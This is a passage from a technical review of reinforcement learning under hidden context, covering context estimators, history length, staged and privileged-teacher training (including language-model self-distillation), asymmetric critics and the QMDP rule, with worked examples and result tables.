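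Ndir and colleagues compared training the estimator on the policy's own loss with training it to predict the next state. They used four simulated tasks and included contexts outside the training range. They scaled scores so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches an agent trained only on the normal context. Training on the policy's loss scored higher on Pendulum (0.38 against −0.10) and Ant, a four-legged robot (1.05 against 0.94), and about the same on CartPole. It scored much lower (0.09 against 0.59) on MountainCar, where a car with unknown and sometimes reversed engine power has to climb a hill. The two methods also differed in when the estimator was trained, because the next-state estimator was trained first and frozen before the policy learned.

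The MountainCar result shows the risk of judging an estimator on its training contexts. Training the estimator with the policy's own loss had earned almost five times as much reward over the course of training. A separate model also predicted the engine power more accurately from the resulting code, with a squared error of 15.9, against 24.9 from the next-state code. On Pendulum, the length could be predicted slightly more accurately from the next-state code, but that code led to worse returns. How accurately the context can be predicted from a code is therefore a poor guide to how well the policy will act on that code.

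Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, argue that parameters are the wrong thing to encode because different parameters can have the same effect. A heavier load and stiffer joints both make a robot harder to accelerate. They add a contrastive loss, which draws together the codes of histories with the same dynamics and pushes other codes apart. For two histories i and j with the same dynamics, it is:

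loss = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)) ÷ sum over all other histories k of exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)) ]

Here sim measures how closely two codes point in the same direction. Training requires knowing which histories share the same dynamics, but not the parameter values. Xu and colleagues combined this loss with next-state prediction and the reinforcement-learning loss, and compared the result with RMA on four simulated robots. The scores are for parameters within the training range.

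| Policy | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 1,767 | 3,170 | 4,266 | 4,730 |
| RMA, true code | 1,800 | 3,132 | 6,713 | 3,818 |
| RMA, inferred code | 1,678 | 3,194 | 6,636 | 4,108 |
| Next-state and reinforcement-learning losses | 2,030 | 2,462 | 5,128 | 2,888 |
| The same, with the contrastive loss | 3,239 | 4,884 | 5,799 | 5,184 |

The contrastive loss improved the score on every robot, and the full method beat RMA on three of the four. RMA did about as well with the inferred code as with the true one, and its results varied about as much. This is evidence against Xu and colleagues' explanation, which partly blames RMA's unstable results on the difficulty of inferring parameters from motion. On Ant, RMA did worse than a policy with no context, even when it was given the true code. The weakness there must lie in how the policy learned to use the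 code in the first phase, so a better estimator wouldn't fix it.

No target is best on every task. For a controller moving from simulation to a real robot, next-state prediction with a network that can weight its evidence is a reasonable starting point, and a contrastive loss is worth trying if the simulator can label which histories belong together. Training the estimator on the policy's own loss can work better still, but it requires several training runs and a check on new contexts. Predicting the true parameters makes most sense when there are few of them, they can be inferred from the motion, and someone needs to read the estimate.

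### How much history to use

Very short histories are sometimes enough. Yu and colleagues used three time steps, the minimum for learning how forces change an object's motion. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), extending the history from one time step to two gave most of the benefit for a legged robot with faulty joints, and windows of up to seven steps added little. A faulty joint shows up in the difference between two readings, but a hidden failure rate takes many attempts to estimate.

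A longer window averages out more noise, but the robot has to act before the window is full. Iannotta and colleagues found that shorter windows usually did slightly better on the pendulum. With a transformer trained on the true parameters, the return fell from −391 with 10 transitions to −432 with 30. They attribute this to a mismatch between training and testing. The estimator always received a full set of transitions in training, drawn from stored experience of the same context, but in testing it could use only the current episode, so a larger window meant more steps with less evidence than in training. Filling a 30-step window takes the first 15% of a 200-step episode, which is when the policy has to start swinging the pendulum up.

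Training on partly filled windows would remove the mismatch, though the estimator would still have little evidence in the early steps. An estimator that accounts for how few steps it has observed could at least output higher uncertainty, and the policy could then act more cautiously.

Estimators with long windows also respond slowly when the context changes. Kumar and colleagues' simulator redrew the physical parameters with probability 0.01 at each step in testing, more often than in training. With a 50-step window, about 18% of training histories and 39% of test histories therefore mix evidence from before and after a change. Xu and colleagues tested windows of 10, 30, 50 and 70 steps and recommend 50. Their evidence for an exact optimum is weak, because the scores on Ant were 4,087, 2,263, 5,184 and 2,961 as the window grew, which looks more like variation between training runs than an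 effect of length.

Much longer histories can help when the contexts differ widely. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one transformer to control many robot bodies, with a memory of up to about 18 seconds that can span several falls. It has no separate estimator, so the whole network learns from the reinforcement-learning loss. The network's internal signals looked similar for four humanoid robots during the first second, but had formed distinct groups by five seconds. On a two-legged robot without ankles, five seconds of practice before the test raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96, where 1 means reaching the goal. The average across all ten test robots rose only from 0.96 to 0.98, so on most bodies the policy already walked well with little history.

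Gu and colleagues suggest starting with a short window and lengthening it until the history identifies the context reliably. If there are N equally likely contexts and the best possible guess from the window is wrong with probability δ, the rest of the episode can add at most this much information:

−δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) + δ log(N − 1)

For ten contexts and a 5% error rate, that is less than half a bit, out of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the context. This test can require more history than the policy needs, because it also counts errors that confuse contexts calling for the same action. A designer can avoid that by also measuring the return at each window length, and no longer extending the window once the return stops improving.

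## Training the policy: on the true context, on the estimate or in stages

Even a well-trained estimator makes mistakes, so the policy's training matters too. A designer can train the policy on the true context, on the estimates, or on one and then the other.

A policy trained only on the true context never encounters estimation errors during training. This is why, in the invented floor example, the plug-in policy averages only 3 with the 80% sensor, while a policy trained with the sensor learns to walk slowly and earns 4.

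Training on estimates from the start avoids this mismatch, but the estimator's output is close to noise at first, so the policy gains little by using it. As the estimator improves, the same output comes to represent different contexts, and the policy has to relearn what it means. These problems aren't always serious. Iannotta and colleagues trained their policies on estimates throughout, and the best one matched the true-context policy on the pendulum.

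Training in stages is a compromise. The policy first learns from the true context, while the signal is clear, and later practises with estimates.

### Retraining the policy on estimates

*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested staged training on Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. Its method, A-RMA, begins with the two phases of RMA, which train the policy and then the estimator. The policy receives a code that compresses 147 parameters into eight numbers, and the estimator predicts this code from about two seconds of history. A third phase freezes the estimator and retrains the policy by reinforcement learning, with the estimated code as input.

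In the last of the four versions compared in simulation, the robot makes one estimate at the first step and keeps it for the rest of the episode.

| Policy | Mean time to fall | Return | Mean jerk of the joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| True context | 14.2 s | 340.0 | 0.28 |
| Plug-in (RMA) | 11.4 s | 273.6 | 0.92 |
| Retrained on estimates (A-RMA) | 14.0 s | 335.8 | 0.30 |
| A-RMA, estimate frozen at the first step | 7.1 s | 158.5 | 0.64 |

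The plug-in policy fell 2.8 seconds sooner than the true-context policy, and retraining recovered 2.6 of those seconds. Retraining didn't change the estimator, so the plug-in policy fell sooner mostly because it couldn't handle imperfect estimates, not because it lacked evidence about the context. The result with the frozen estimate shows that the retrained policy hadn't simply learned to ignore its estimates.

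This is the clearest test of staged training, but it is small. Each figure comes from 10 episodes, which ended after 20 seconds if the robot hadn't fallen. The retrained policy also had 2,000 more rounds of training, and no plug-in policy was given the same extra training on the true context. In a second, more accurate simulator, the two policies performed much more similarly. Both could follow all 147 test commands and stay upright at a friction of 0.2, below the training minimum of 0.3, though the plug-in policy drifted further sideways. With the retrained policy, the real Cassie walked over wet plastic and foam and towed a load of about 40 kilograms, but those tests didn't include the plug-in policy.

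### Encoding only what the robot can infer

A-RMA leaves the estimator's errors in place and adapts the policy to them. Another approach is to stop the policy from relying on details that the estimator can't recover. Fu, Cheng and Pathak (2022) did this in *Deep Whole-Body Control* for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, using a method they call regularized online adaptation.

It trains the policy, the encoder μ and the estimator φ together. The combined loss is:

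loss = −J + λ × ‖μ(c) − fixed φ(h)‖ + ‖fixed μ(c) − φ(h)‖

"Fixed" marks a quantity that the term doesn't adjust. The first term trains the policy and the encoder to raise the expected return J. The last term trains the estimator to predict the true code, as in RMA. The middle term, which is new, pulls the true code towards the estimate.

Suppose the code includes the exact strength of one motor, which the history doesn't reveal. The estimator can't match that part of the code, so the middle term stays large. The encoder can reduce this term by leaving out the motor's strength, and will do so unless including it raises the return by more than the penalty. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the encoder can first learn which information is useful. RMA is the special case in which λ stays at 0 and the estimator is trained afterwards.

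Fu and colleagues tested three training runs of each method, with 1,000 episodes per run. Many test conditions lay outside the training range. For example, test loads included 5 to 6 kilograms, while training loads were at most 3 kilograms.

| Policy | Survival with the true context | Survival with estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty (RMA) | 98.3% | 95.2% |
| With the penalty | 97.8% | 97.4% |

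The penalty lowered the true-context policy's performance by half a percentage point, but it reduced the loss caused by using estimates from 3.1 points to 0.4. A context-blind policy survived 95.8% of the time, slightly more than RMA, but mostly by standing still.

The average distance between the true and estimated codes also fell, from 0.31 to 0.0002. This is weaker evidence than the survival rates, because the encoder can also reduce the distance by making all its codes smaller.

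To avoid A-RMA's third phase, Cheng, Kumar and Pathak (2023), in *Legs as Manipulator*, used a variant of the method on a four-legged robot that climbs walls and presses buttons with its front legs. When they replaced the true code with the estimate, RMA's error in following speed commands rose from 0.23 to 0.39, while their method's rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Part of the improvement came from a separate network that estimated the robot's own motion. Without it, the error was 0.32. The comparison shows that joint training does better than no correction, but it didn't include A-RMA, so it can't show whether joint training is better than a third phase.

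### Copying a teacher that sees more

Designers often train a learner to copy the actions of a teacher, a policy that acts on the true context. Copying is usually easier than reinforcement learning because the learner gets a target action at every step instead of an occasional reward. But the learner can't reproduce actions that depend on something it can't see, just as an estimator can't predict a code it can't infer. The performance it unavoidably loses as a result is called the imitation gap.

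Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best possible copy averages the teacher's actions over everything the learner can't tell apart. If o is what the learner observes and s is the full state:

copy(a | o) = average of teacher(a | s) over all states s that produce o

A lighthouse example shows how copying a teacher that knows the true context can fail. The learner starts in the middle of a corridor, N steps from each end, and can see only a few cells ahead. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows where it is and walks straight to it. Until the learner sees an end, the teacher goes left in half of the possible cases and right in the other half, so a learner that copies it wanders left and right at random. A better policy would walk to one end and turn round if the goal wasn't there.

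Suppose N is 10 and the agent can see one cell in each direction. The teacher takes 10 steps. The better policy takes 9 steps to see an end and then 10 more on average to reach the goal, for a total of 19. A random walk takes n² steps on average to get n cells from its start, so the copy takes 81 steps to see an end and 91 in total. That is 81 more than the teacher, of which 9 are due to unavoidable ambiguity and 72 to copying. If N is 100, the better policy takes 199 steps and the copy about 9,900.

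The example assumes that the learner also trains on states that the teacher wouldn't visit. If it trained only on recordings of the teacher's walks, it would make a different mistake. In those recordings, the teacher steps right first only when the goal is on the right. A learner that remembers its path would therefore pick a direction at random and keep going, treating its own first step as evidence of where the goal is. Ortega and colleagues described this self-delusion. Half the time, the learner would arrive at the wrong end, which never happens in the recordings.

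Copying can also do worse than the plug-in approach. On the invented floor, a robot with the 80% sensor would copy the teacher by walking fast after 80% of "dry" readings and 20% of "wet" ones. It would average 0.6, compared with 3 for the plug-in policy and 4 for always walking slowly. The copy reproduces how often the teacher takes each action, but the training target doesn't include how bad a mistake is.

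A common remedy is to imitate the teacher first and then continue with reinforcement learning. Weihs and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example with four doors. One door always gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code that the agent doesn't know. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. An agent trained to imitate the teacher can't tell which door that is, so it picks one of the three at random and gets −2/3 on average. The best policy without the teacher's knowledge is to enter the code, but the agent has learned never to try that door. Reinforcement learning would have to reverse this and then find the code by trial and error.

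Their own method, ADVISOR, decides state by state how much to copy:

loss = w × copying loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement-learning loss

In ADVISOR, a second network is trained to predict the teacher's action from the learner's observations. The imitation weight w is close to 1 where the prediction is accurate, so the learner copies the teacher, and close to 0 elsewhere, so the learner relies on rewards. This avoids harmful copying, but the learner gets almost no help from a teacher that uses hidden information almost everywhere. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, found that for this reason ADVISOR did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots with noisy sensors.

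### Teachers that a learner can copy

Instead of repairing the copy, a designer can change the teacher. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state a condition that is sufficient for a perfect copy. Once the learner's observations are known, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else:

teacher(a | learner's observations, hidden information) = teacher(a | learner's observations)

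A lighthouse teacher meets this condition if it always checks the right-hand end first, but also if it never moves. The condition therefore guarantees only that the learner can match the teacher, not that the teacher performs well. Whether a teacher meets it also depends on the learner's memory. A robot that remembers its last fifty steps may be able to copy a teacher that adjusts its gait to the friction, while a robot without memory can't.

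RAIL (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning) is meant to meet the condition by restricting what the teacher's policy receives. One encoder processes the teacher's observations and another processes the learner's. A contrastive loss pulls together the two codes for the same moment and pushes apart codes for different moments. The codes therefore keep information available to both the teacher and the learner, such as the agent's position, and tend to lose information available only to the teacher. The policy trains on the teacher's codes and receives the learner's codes in deployment.

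Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy but not the encoders. If it also adjusted the encoders, it would push the teacher's encoder to include hidden information, because that raises the teacher's reward. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed this, the learner's success rate in their Corners task fell from 100% to 28%.

In Corners, the agent has to reach one of four corners of a grid, and only the teacher knows which one. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells, while the learner sees only the three in front of it. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows where boxes are in a room, while the learner has a camera with a narrow view. The table shows the learner's success rates, averaged over five training runs.

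| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings of the teacher | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| Copying the teacher's advice in states the learner visits (DAgger) | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Penalising the teacher for actions the learner can't match (SITT) | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Plain copying failed because of the missing information. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learner the same observations as the teacher, the other copying methods matched or came close to the teacher's performance. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also solved the two grid tasks. RAIL outperformed it only on the camera task and on a fourth task, a simulated running robot, where RAIL scored 2,510 against 1,824. On that robot, RAIL's restricted teacher also beat the unrestricted one, by 2,628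 to 2,187. Removing hidden information can't explain that result, so part of RAIL's success probably comes from learning better codes.

The hidden information can have value even when the gap between RAIL's teacher and learner is zero. In Corners, a separate network could predict the target corner from the teacher's initial code only 25.4% of the time, about as often as by chance. RAIL's teacher therefore has to search for the corner too. Success rates don't reflect the time spent searching, because they count a slow success the same as a quick one.

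RAIL also trains the policy on a moving signal, because its encoders keep changing while the policy learns. To limit this, it penalises encoder updates that change the policy's outputs. Without the penalty, the learner's success in TunnelVision fell from 100% to 53% and the teacher's to 55%. Results in Corners and CollectHealth hardly changed, so the harm from a moving signal depends on the task.

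Guided Policy Optimization keeps the teacher's hidden information but never lets the teacher get far ahead. Li and colleagues call the teacher the guider, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The guider acts in the environment and collects data.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider slightly.
3. The learner copies the improved guider.
4. The guider's policy goes back to match the learner's.

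They explain the benefit with a choice between two doors, each equally likely to be correct. The correct door earns 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right, and the wrong door earns nothing. A teacher that knows the answer always opens the correct door, so a policy that imitates it without knowing the answer picks at random and averages 0.75. Always opening the left door would average 1.

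Suppose the guider and the learner both start by choosing left or right at random. After one small improvement, the guider might choose left 60% of the time when left is correct, and 45% when right is correct. The shift towards right is half as large because the reward for right is half as large. The learner copies the average, 52.5%, and the guider restarts from there. Over many rounds, the learner moves towards always choosing left. The small steps preserve the difference in rewards, which would be lost if the learner copied a fully trained teacher.

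Li and colleagues proved that if every step is exact, the learner's updates match those of a standard reinforcement-learning method applied directly to the learner. In practice, their versions keep the guider close to the learner instead of fully resetting it, and also train the learner with some reinforcement learning.

In tests on simulated robots with noisy sensors and no readings of joint speed, the two main versions generally did best, ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning with a value function that sees the full state. Methods that copied a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the tasks and got worse quickly as the noise increased. The new method also did better on most of 15 memory tasks, but on a hard counting task it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner's memory network couldn't retain the information it needed for that task, so the guider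 learned behaviour that the learner couldn't copy.

### Language models that see the answer in training

The same problem now arises for language models in on-policy self-distillation, a training method in which one model serves as both learner and teacher. The learner gets a maths problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, gets both the problem and a worked solution. At each point in the learner's attempt, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the learner trains to match those probabilities.

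*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the learner can again do no better than match the teacher's average over the hidden information. The loss that remains is the mutual information between the hidden solution and the teacher's next token, given what the learner sees. It is zero exactly when the teacher meets RAIL's condition.

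A strong enough model could work out the solution from the problem, so the solution isn't hidden the way a distant goal is. To measure how much the solution helps in practice, Hossain and colleagues used Qwen3, a family of open models. They cut off the learner's attempts at various points and let the model continue with and without the solution. The table shows how often the continuation reached the correct answer.

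| Model and original attempt | With the solution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, failed | 77% | 37% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, correct | 99% | 95% |
| 4 billion parameters, failed | 67% | 50% |
| 4 billion parameters, correct | 99% | 97% |

The teacher's advantage is largest on failed attempts, where it depends on information that the learner doesn't have. An unrelated solution gave no benefit, which confirms that the content matters. About 70% of the attempts used in ordinary self-distillation fail to reach a correct answer, mostly because they run out of space. The learner therefore gets most of its training on the attempts where it is least able to copy the teacher.

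Their remedy, OASIS, generates eight attempts per problem, checks the final answers and trains only on the shortest correct attempt. The teacher sees another of the model's own attempts, usually a failed one, instead of the written solution. Like ADVISOR, OASIS restricts copying to places where the learner can follow the teacher, but it uses the correctness of the final answer to find those places. The scores are average percentages on three maths competitions.

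| Parameters | Before training | Ordinary self-distillation | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| 4 billion | 59.9 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| 8 billion | 62.6 | 62.8 | 65.8 |

The difference for the smallest model is too small to be conclusive, and most scores come from a single training run. OASIS also has to generate more text, 43.5 million tokens against 2.8 million for the smallest model. When ordinary self-distillation trained on four times as many problems as OASIS, OASIS's lead shrank to 0.1 points for the 4-billion model and 1.0 for the 8-billion one. The clearest practical advantage of OASIS is that it still needed no written solutions.

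Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, shows a more visible symptom of the gap, in which a trained model appeals to a "reference solution" that isn't in its prompt. Zhang's remedy uses two teachers. One sees the first half of the solution without the final answer, and the other sees all of it. The training target starts from the first teacher's probabilities and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the two:

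log target = log half + λ × (log full − log half) + a constant

This method averaged 70.3 across seven benchmarks in maths, coding, science and medicine, compared with 67.9 for copying the fully informed teacher and 65.2 for copying the half-informed one. The rest of the solution is therefore useful, but adding only part of its effect worked better than copying all of it. In a separate maths run, an average of 7.5 answers per checkpoint took such shortcuts, down from 13.0.

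Other results cast doubt on how much of the benefit comes from the hidden solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found that teachers that saw only the problem often matched or beat teachers that saw the solution. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length before answering and the learner did not. Similarly, in the smallest model Hossain and colleagues measured, the solution's content accounted for 30% of the difference between the teacher's and the learner's probabilities, while the prompt format that switches on extended reasoning accounted for 55%.

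The effect also depends on the learner. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, reports that the same hidden information can harm models that reason at length and help models trained to follow instructions. One possible reason, cited in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), is that copying a teacher that already has the solution can make a model less likely to check and correct its own work. A sensible baseline is therefore a teacher that reasons at length without seeing the solution. If this teacher works as well, leaving the solution out avoids the imitation gap.

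## Training the value function: when it may see the true context and the policy may not

A policy that relies on the true context in training has to do without it in deployment. A value function often avoids this problem because many methods need it only in training. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function that scores the actor's choices. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can receive the friction, the load or any other information available in the simulator. Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic method.

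A critic that receives the true context can still estimate values wrongly if it doesn't also receive the agent's history. A value is the expected return under a particular policy, and the policy's next actions depend on what the agent has observed. Without that history, the critic's estimate can reflect actions the agent won't take.

### How a state-only critic misleads the policy

A common training method compares what happened after an action with what the critic expected:

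δ = r + γ × V(after the action) − V(before the action)

Training makes actions with a high δ more likely and those with a low δ less likely. The policy gradient is the average of these updates to the policy.

On the invented floor, walking slowly always earns 4, and walking fast earns 10 or −30 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted. Suppose the robot has no sensor but can again lose 1 point to test the floor first. Testing and then choosing the right gait earns 6 on average. Early in training, the robot tests a quarter of the time and otherwise walks slowly without testing, so it averages 4.5.

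A state-only critic receives the type of floor and the robot's position, which are the same before and after the test. The two values in the formula therefore cancel, and δ for testing is always −1, the penalty for testing. Trained with this formula, the critic converges to values of 5.25 for a dry floor and 3.75 for a wet one. Walking slowly then gets a δ of −1.25 on dry floors and 0.25 on wet ones, or −0.5 on average. Testing is worth 2 points more than walking slowly, but its average δ is 0.5 lower, so the robot learns to stop testing.

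A critic that also knows whether the robot has tested gives different values:

| | Dry | Wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5.25 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| After the test | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Testing now gets a δ of −1 + 10 − 5.25 = 3.75 on dry floors and −1 + 4 − 3.75 = −0.75 on wet ones. The average is 1.5, which is how much higher the average return from testing is than the robot's current average of 4.5.

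The bias comes from using the critic to estimate the rewards that follow the action. If training instead used the actual rewards up to the end of the episode, subtracting a value that depends only on the state would change only the noise in the policy updates. The robot can't see the floor when it chooses an action, so the subtraction doesn't favour any action on average.

Baisero and Amato (2021) proved in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that values that depend only on the state, V(s), are biased in general. Two histories can produce the same belief but lead the policy to act differently, and so have different true values. Averaging V(s) over the belief gives both histories the same value, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

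Their own example shows that the bias doesn't require a test. A hidden state is either good or bad, with equal probability, and never changes. The good state always produces a "good" signal, and the bad state produces one half the time. The policy copies the latest signal as its action and earns 1 whenever that action is "good". With γ = 0.9, the good state is worth 10 and the bad state 5. After one "good" signal, the good state has a probability of 2/3, so the state values average 8.33. The true value is 8.5, because the agent is certain to earn 1 on this step, while the bad state's value includes only a 50% chance of earning it.

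For a policy with memory, V(s) may not have a definite value, because the agent can reach the same state at different times and after different histories, and the state doesn't determine how much weight each history should get. Baisero and Amato note that the critic's target can then change with each batch of training data.

The bias disappears if the policy uses only its current observation and that observation fully reveals the state. They say this was the case in the work that introduced asymmetric critics, where a robot's camera had an almost unobstructed view of its workspace. Success there is weak evidence that a state-only critic will work when something important is hidden.

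### Giving the critic the history as well

Baisero and Amato's correction is to give the critic both the history and the state. The history determines how the agent will act, and the state determines how the world will respond. Averaging over the states that are possible given the history recovers the value the policy gradient needs:

V(h) = sum over s of P(s | h) × V(h, s)

In the table above, the values before the test average (5.25 + 3.75) ÷ 2 = 4.5, as they should. The same holds for action values, so replacing Q(h, a) with Q(h, s, a) leaves the average gradient unchanged. The replacement adds some noise, such as the spread between 3.75 and −0.75 for testing, but this noise shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of the state.

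Baisero and Amato argue that V(h) already contains all the information the gradient needs, but is hard to learn because the critic has to work out what matters from a long history. They conjecture that the state helps, even though the average is the same, because it gives the critic a ready-made summary. They also conjecture that, in theory, a state drawn at random from the belief would do as well as the true one.

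They compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent must choose between an exit worth 1 and an exit worth −1, and can first visit a priest to learn which is which. Only the critic with both inputs led to a policy that solved these tasks. The state-only critic gave the fork between the exits the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, which is the same mistake as in the floor example.

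The state-only critic also failed on two memory tasks, led to worse behaviour on two shopping tasks and became unstable on a cleaning task. It did well on only one of the eight tasks. On the six tasks other than Heaven-Hell, the critic with both inputs matched or beat the better of the other two critics. The tasks were chosen to require memory or information gathering, so the results show how harmful the bias can be but don't measure its usual effect.

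### Does the critic need the whole state?

A critic that receives only the agent's memory can also go wrong if that memory leaves out useful evidence. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) calls such a memory aliased, meaning that it can be the same after two histories that should lead to different beliefs. The critic then predicts future values from a summary that doesn't determine what happens next.

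They derived upper limits on the critic's error after a finite amount of training. Without the state, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit contains an extra term of roughly:

2/(1 − γ) × expected sum over k of γᵏᵐ × d(km)

Here d(km) is the total-variation distance, at step km, between the belief given the full history and the belief given only the memory, and m is the number of steps of actual reward the method uses before relying on the critic's estimate. Adding the state to the critic's inputs removes the d(km) term, because the state and the memory together determine the probabilities of what comes next. A similar term disappears from the upper bound on the policy's shortfall.

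The theory identifies a source of error but gives a poor estimate of its size. If the two beliefs always differ by 0.1, γ = 0.99 and m = 1, the term is 2,000, even though no return can exceed 100. With m = 10 it is still about 209. The proofs also assume linear value functions and a fixed rule for updating the memory, whereas most current agents learn both with neural networks. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that another term, the error in fitting the policy gradient, may grow when the critic receives the state.

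The full state isn't always available or necessary. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that the critic can receive any signal generated from the current state, as long as it also receives the history. Averaging over the possible signals again gives the right value. The signal could be the friction alone, or the action that an expert with the true context would take. Using the expert's action this way creates no imitation gap, because it only helps to predict returns and the policy doesn't copy it.

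Any such signal leaves the gradient unbiased, but some are more useful than others. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests for choosing one. Before training the agent, a designer can predict both the return and the signal from the history and action, then check whether the prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal contains information about the return that the history and action don't. The designer can also train critics with and without the signal and compare how well they predict returns.

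This was tested in a small artificial environment whose state had five features. The policy observed features 1 and 2, and the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The score is the sum of the test returns throughout training, so faster learning raises it.

| Signal given to the critic with the history | Score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None | 106 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 107 |
| Features 1, 2 and 4 | 108 |
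| Features 1, 2 and 5 | 110 |
| Features 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 123 |
| All five | 119 |

The critic needed both features that determined the reward. Leaving out the irrelevant third feature may have helped slightly, but scores varied by 15,000 to 20,000 between the ten runs, so the difference between 123 and 119 isn't reliable. The table also shows a limit of the second test, since adding feature 4 alone improved the prediction of returns but barely changed the score.

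On 12 benchmark tasks, critics given a selected signal often matched or beat critics given the full state. In a card-matching game, the full state seemed to make learning harder, possibly because it contained many irrelevant details. But the full state was slightly better on a Heaven-Hell task, and the critic with no extra signal did best on a simple memory task. For six of the tasks, Ebi and colleagues show only the best of the signals they tried, so those results somewhat overstate how well the method would work for a designer who had to choose a signal in advance.

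### Reusing the policy's memory

A critic that receives the history usually needs its own recurrent network, in addition to the policy's. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that the second network is unnecessary. Their critic receives the true state and the policy's memory, z.

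The proof follows one step of the process. The policy chooses its action from z alone. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the next state determines the probabilities of the next observation. The old memory, the action and the new observation determine the new memory. Given s and z, nothing else in the history affects the future, so V(s, z) = V(s, h), even if z has lost much of the evidence about the state.

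When a policy acts on an estimated context, the critic needs the information the estimator will use next, and the current estimate alone may not contain it. RMA's estimator, for example, takes the last fifty states and actions as input, so two robots with the same estimate but different recent histories can have different estimates a moment later.

In Louette and colleagues' design, the critic takes the memory as input, but the critic's training errors don't adjust the memory. If they did, the memory would be trained for both the critic's predictions and the policy's actions, which can make training unstable.

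In a test of this design, a simulated drone had ten seconds to get within 20 centimetres of an evading drone. The pursuer had only a low-resolution camera, while the critic also received the exact motion of both drones and the evader's flight pattern, which was one of four. One arena was open, and the other had a wall with a gap. Each critic had 20 training runs in each arena.

Training with the memory-state critic led to returns at least as high as training with the critic that had its own history network, and took fewer steps. In the open arena, the critic with its own network did worse, and its results varied more between runs. The state-only critic did about as well as the memory-state critic in the open arena and only slightly worse with the wall.

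This penalty is much smaller than in Baisero and Amato's tasks. Louette and colleagues suggest that the drones' positions already reveal most of what matters for the pursuer's next moves, especially without a wall. The training method may also have helped. It reduces the bias by giving most weight to the actual rewards over roughly the next twenty steps before relying on the critic, whereas Baisero and Amato's method relied on the critic after a single step.

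A fourth critic received the state, the current image and the previous action, and the policy trained with it failed to learn in either arena. Louette and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic needs memory. Lack of memory can't be the whole explanation, because the state-only critic had no memory either and its policy learned well.

### Choosing actions with true-context values

Some agents also use a value function in deployment, to choose their actions. A designer who has trained action values with the true context can reuse them by averaging over the agent's belief b and choosing the action with the highest average:

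value of a = sum over c of b(c) × Q\*(s, a, c)

This is the QMDP rule from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). It improves on the plug-in approach by accounting for how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. For example, the robot walks slowly when there is a 20% chance that the floor is wet.

The rule goes wrong when later decisions also depend on the context. Q\*(s, a, c) is the return of an agent that knows c for all its later choices. Averaging these values accounts for uncertainty about the context when choosing the current action, but assumes that the uncertainty vanishes one step later. V(h, s) avoids this problem because it is the return of the policy in training, which still won't have access to the state at the next step.

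Suppose the robot on the invented floor can also wait, which loses half a point and reveals nothing. It has no sensor, so it starts with even odds.

| Action | Dry, context known afterwards | Wet, context known afterwards | QMDP average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk slowly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Walk fast | 10 | −30 | −10 | −10 |
| Test | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

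The true value of waiting is 5.5 because the robot could still test afterwards. The QMDP average is 6.5 because it is calculated as if the robot will know the floor after waiting. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing, and faces the same choice with the same averages. After 20 steps it has lost 10 points and still hasn't crossed. The rule overestimates future rewards and ignores the value of the information from the test, because it treats every action as equally informative.

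If waiting weren't an option, the robot would test and earn 6. Testing would be the right choice, but the robot would make it only because the QMDP rule assumes that any action that delays the crossing will reveal the floor. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) therefore points out that the claim that a QMDP agent never gathers information is too strong.

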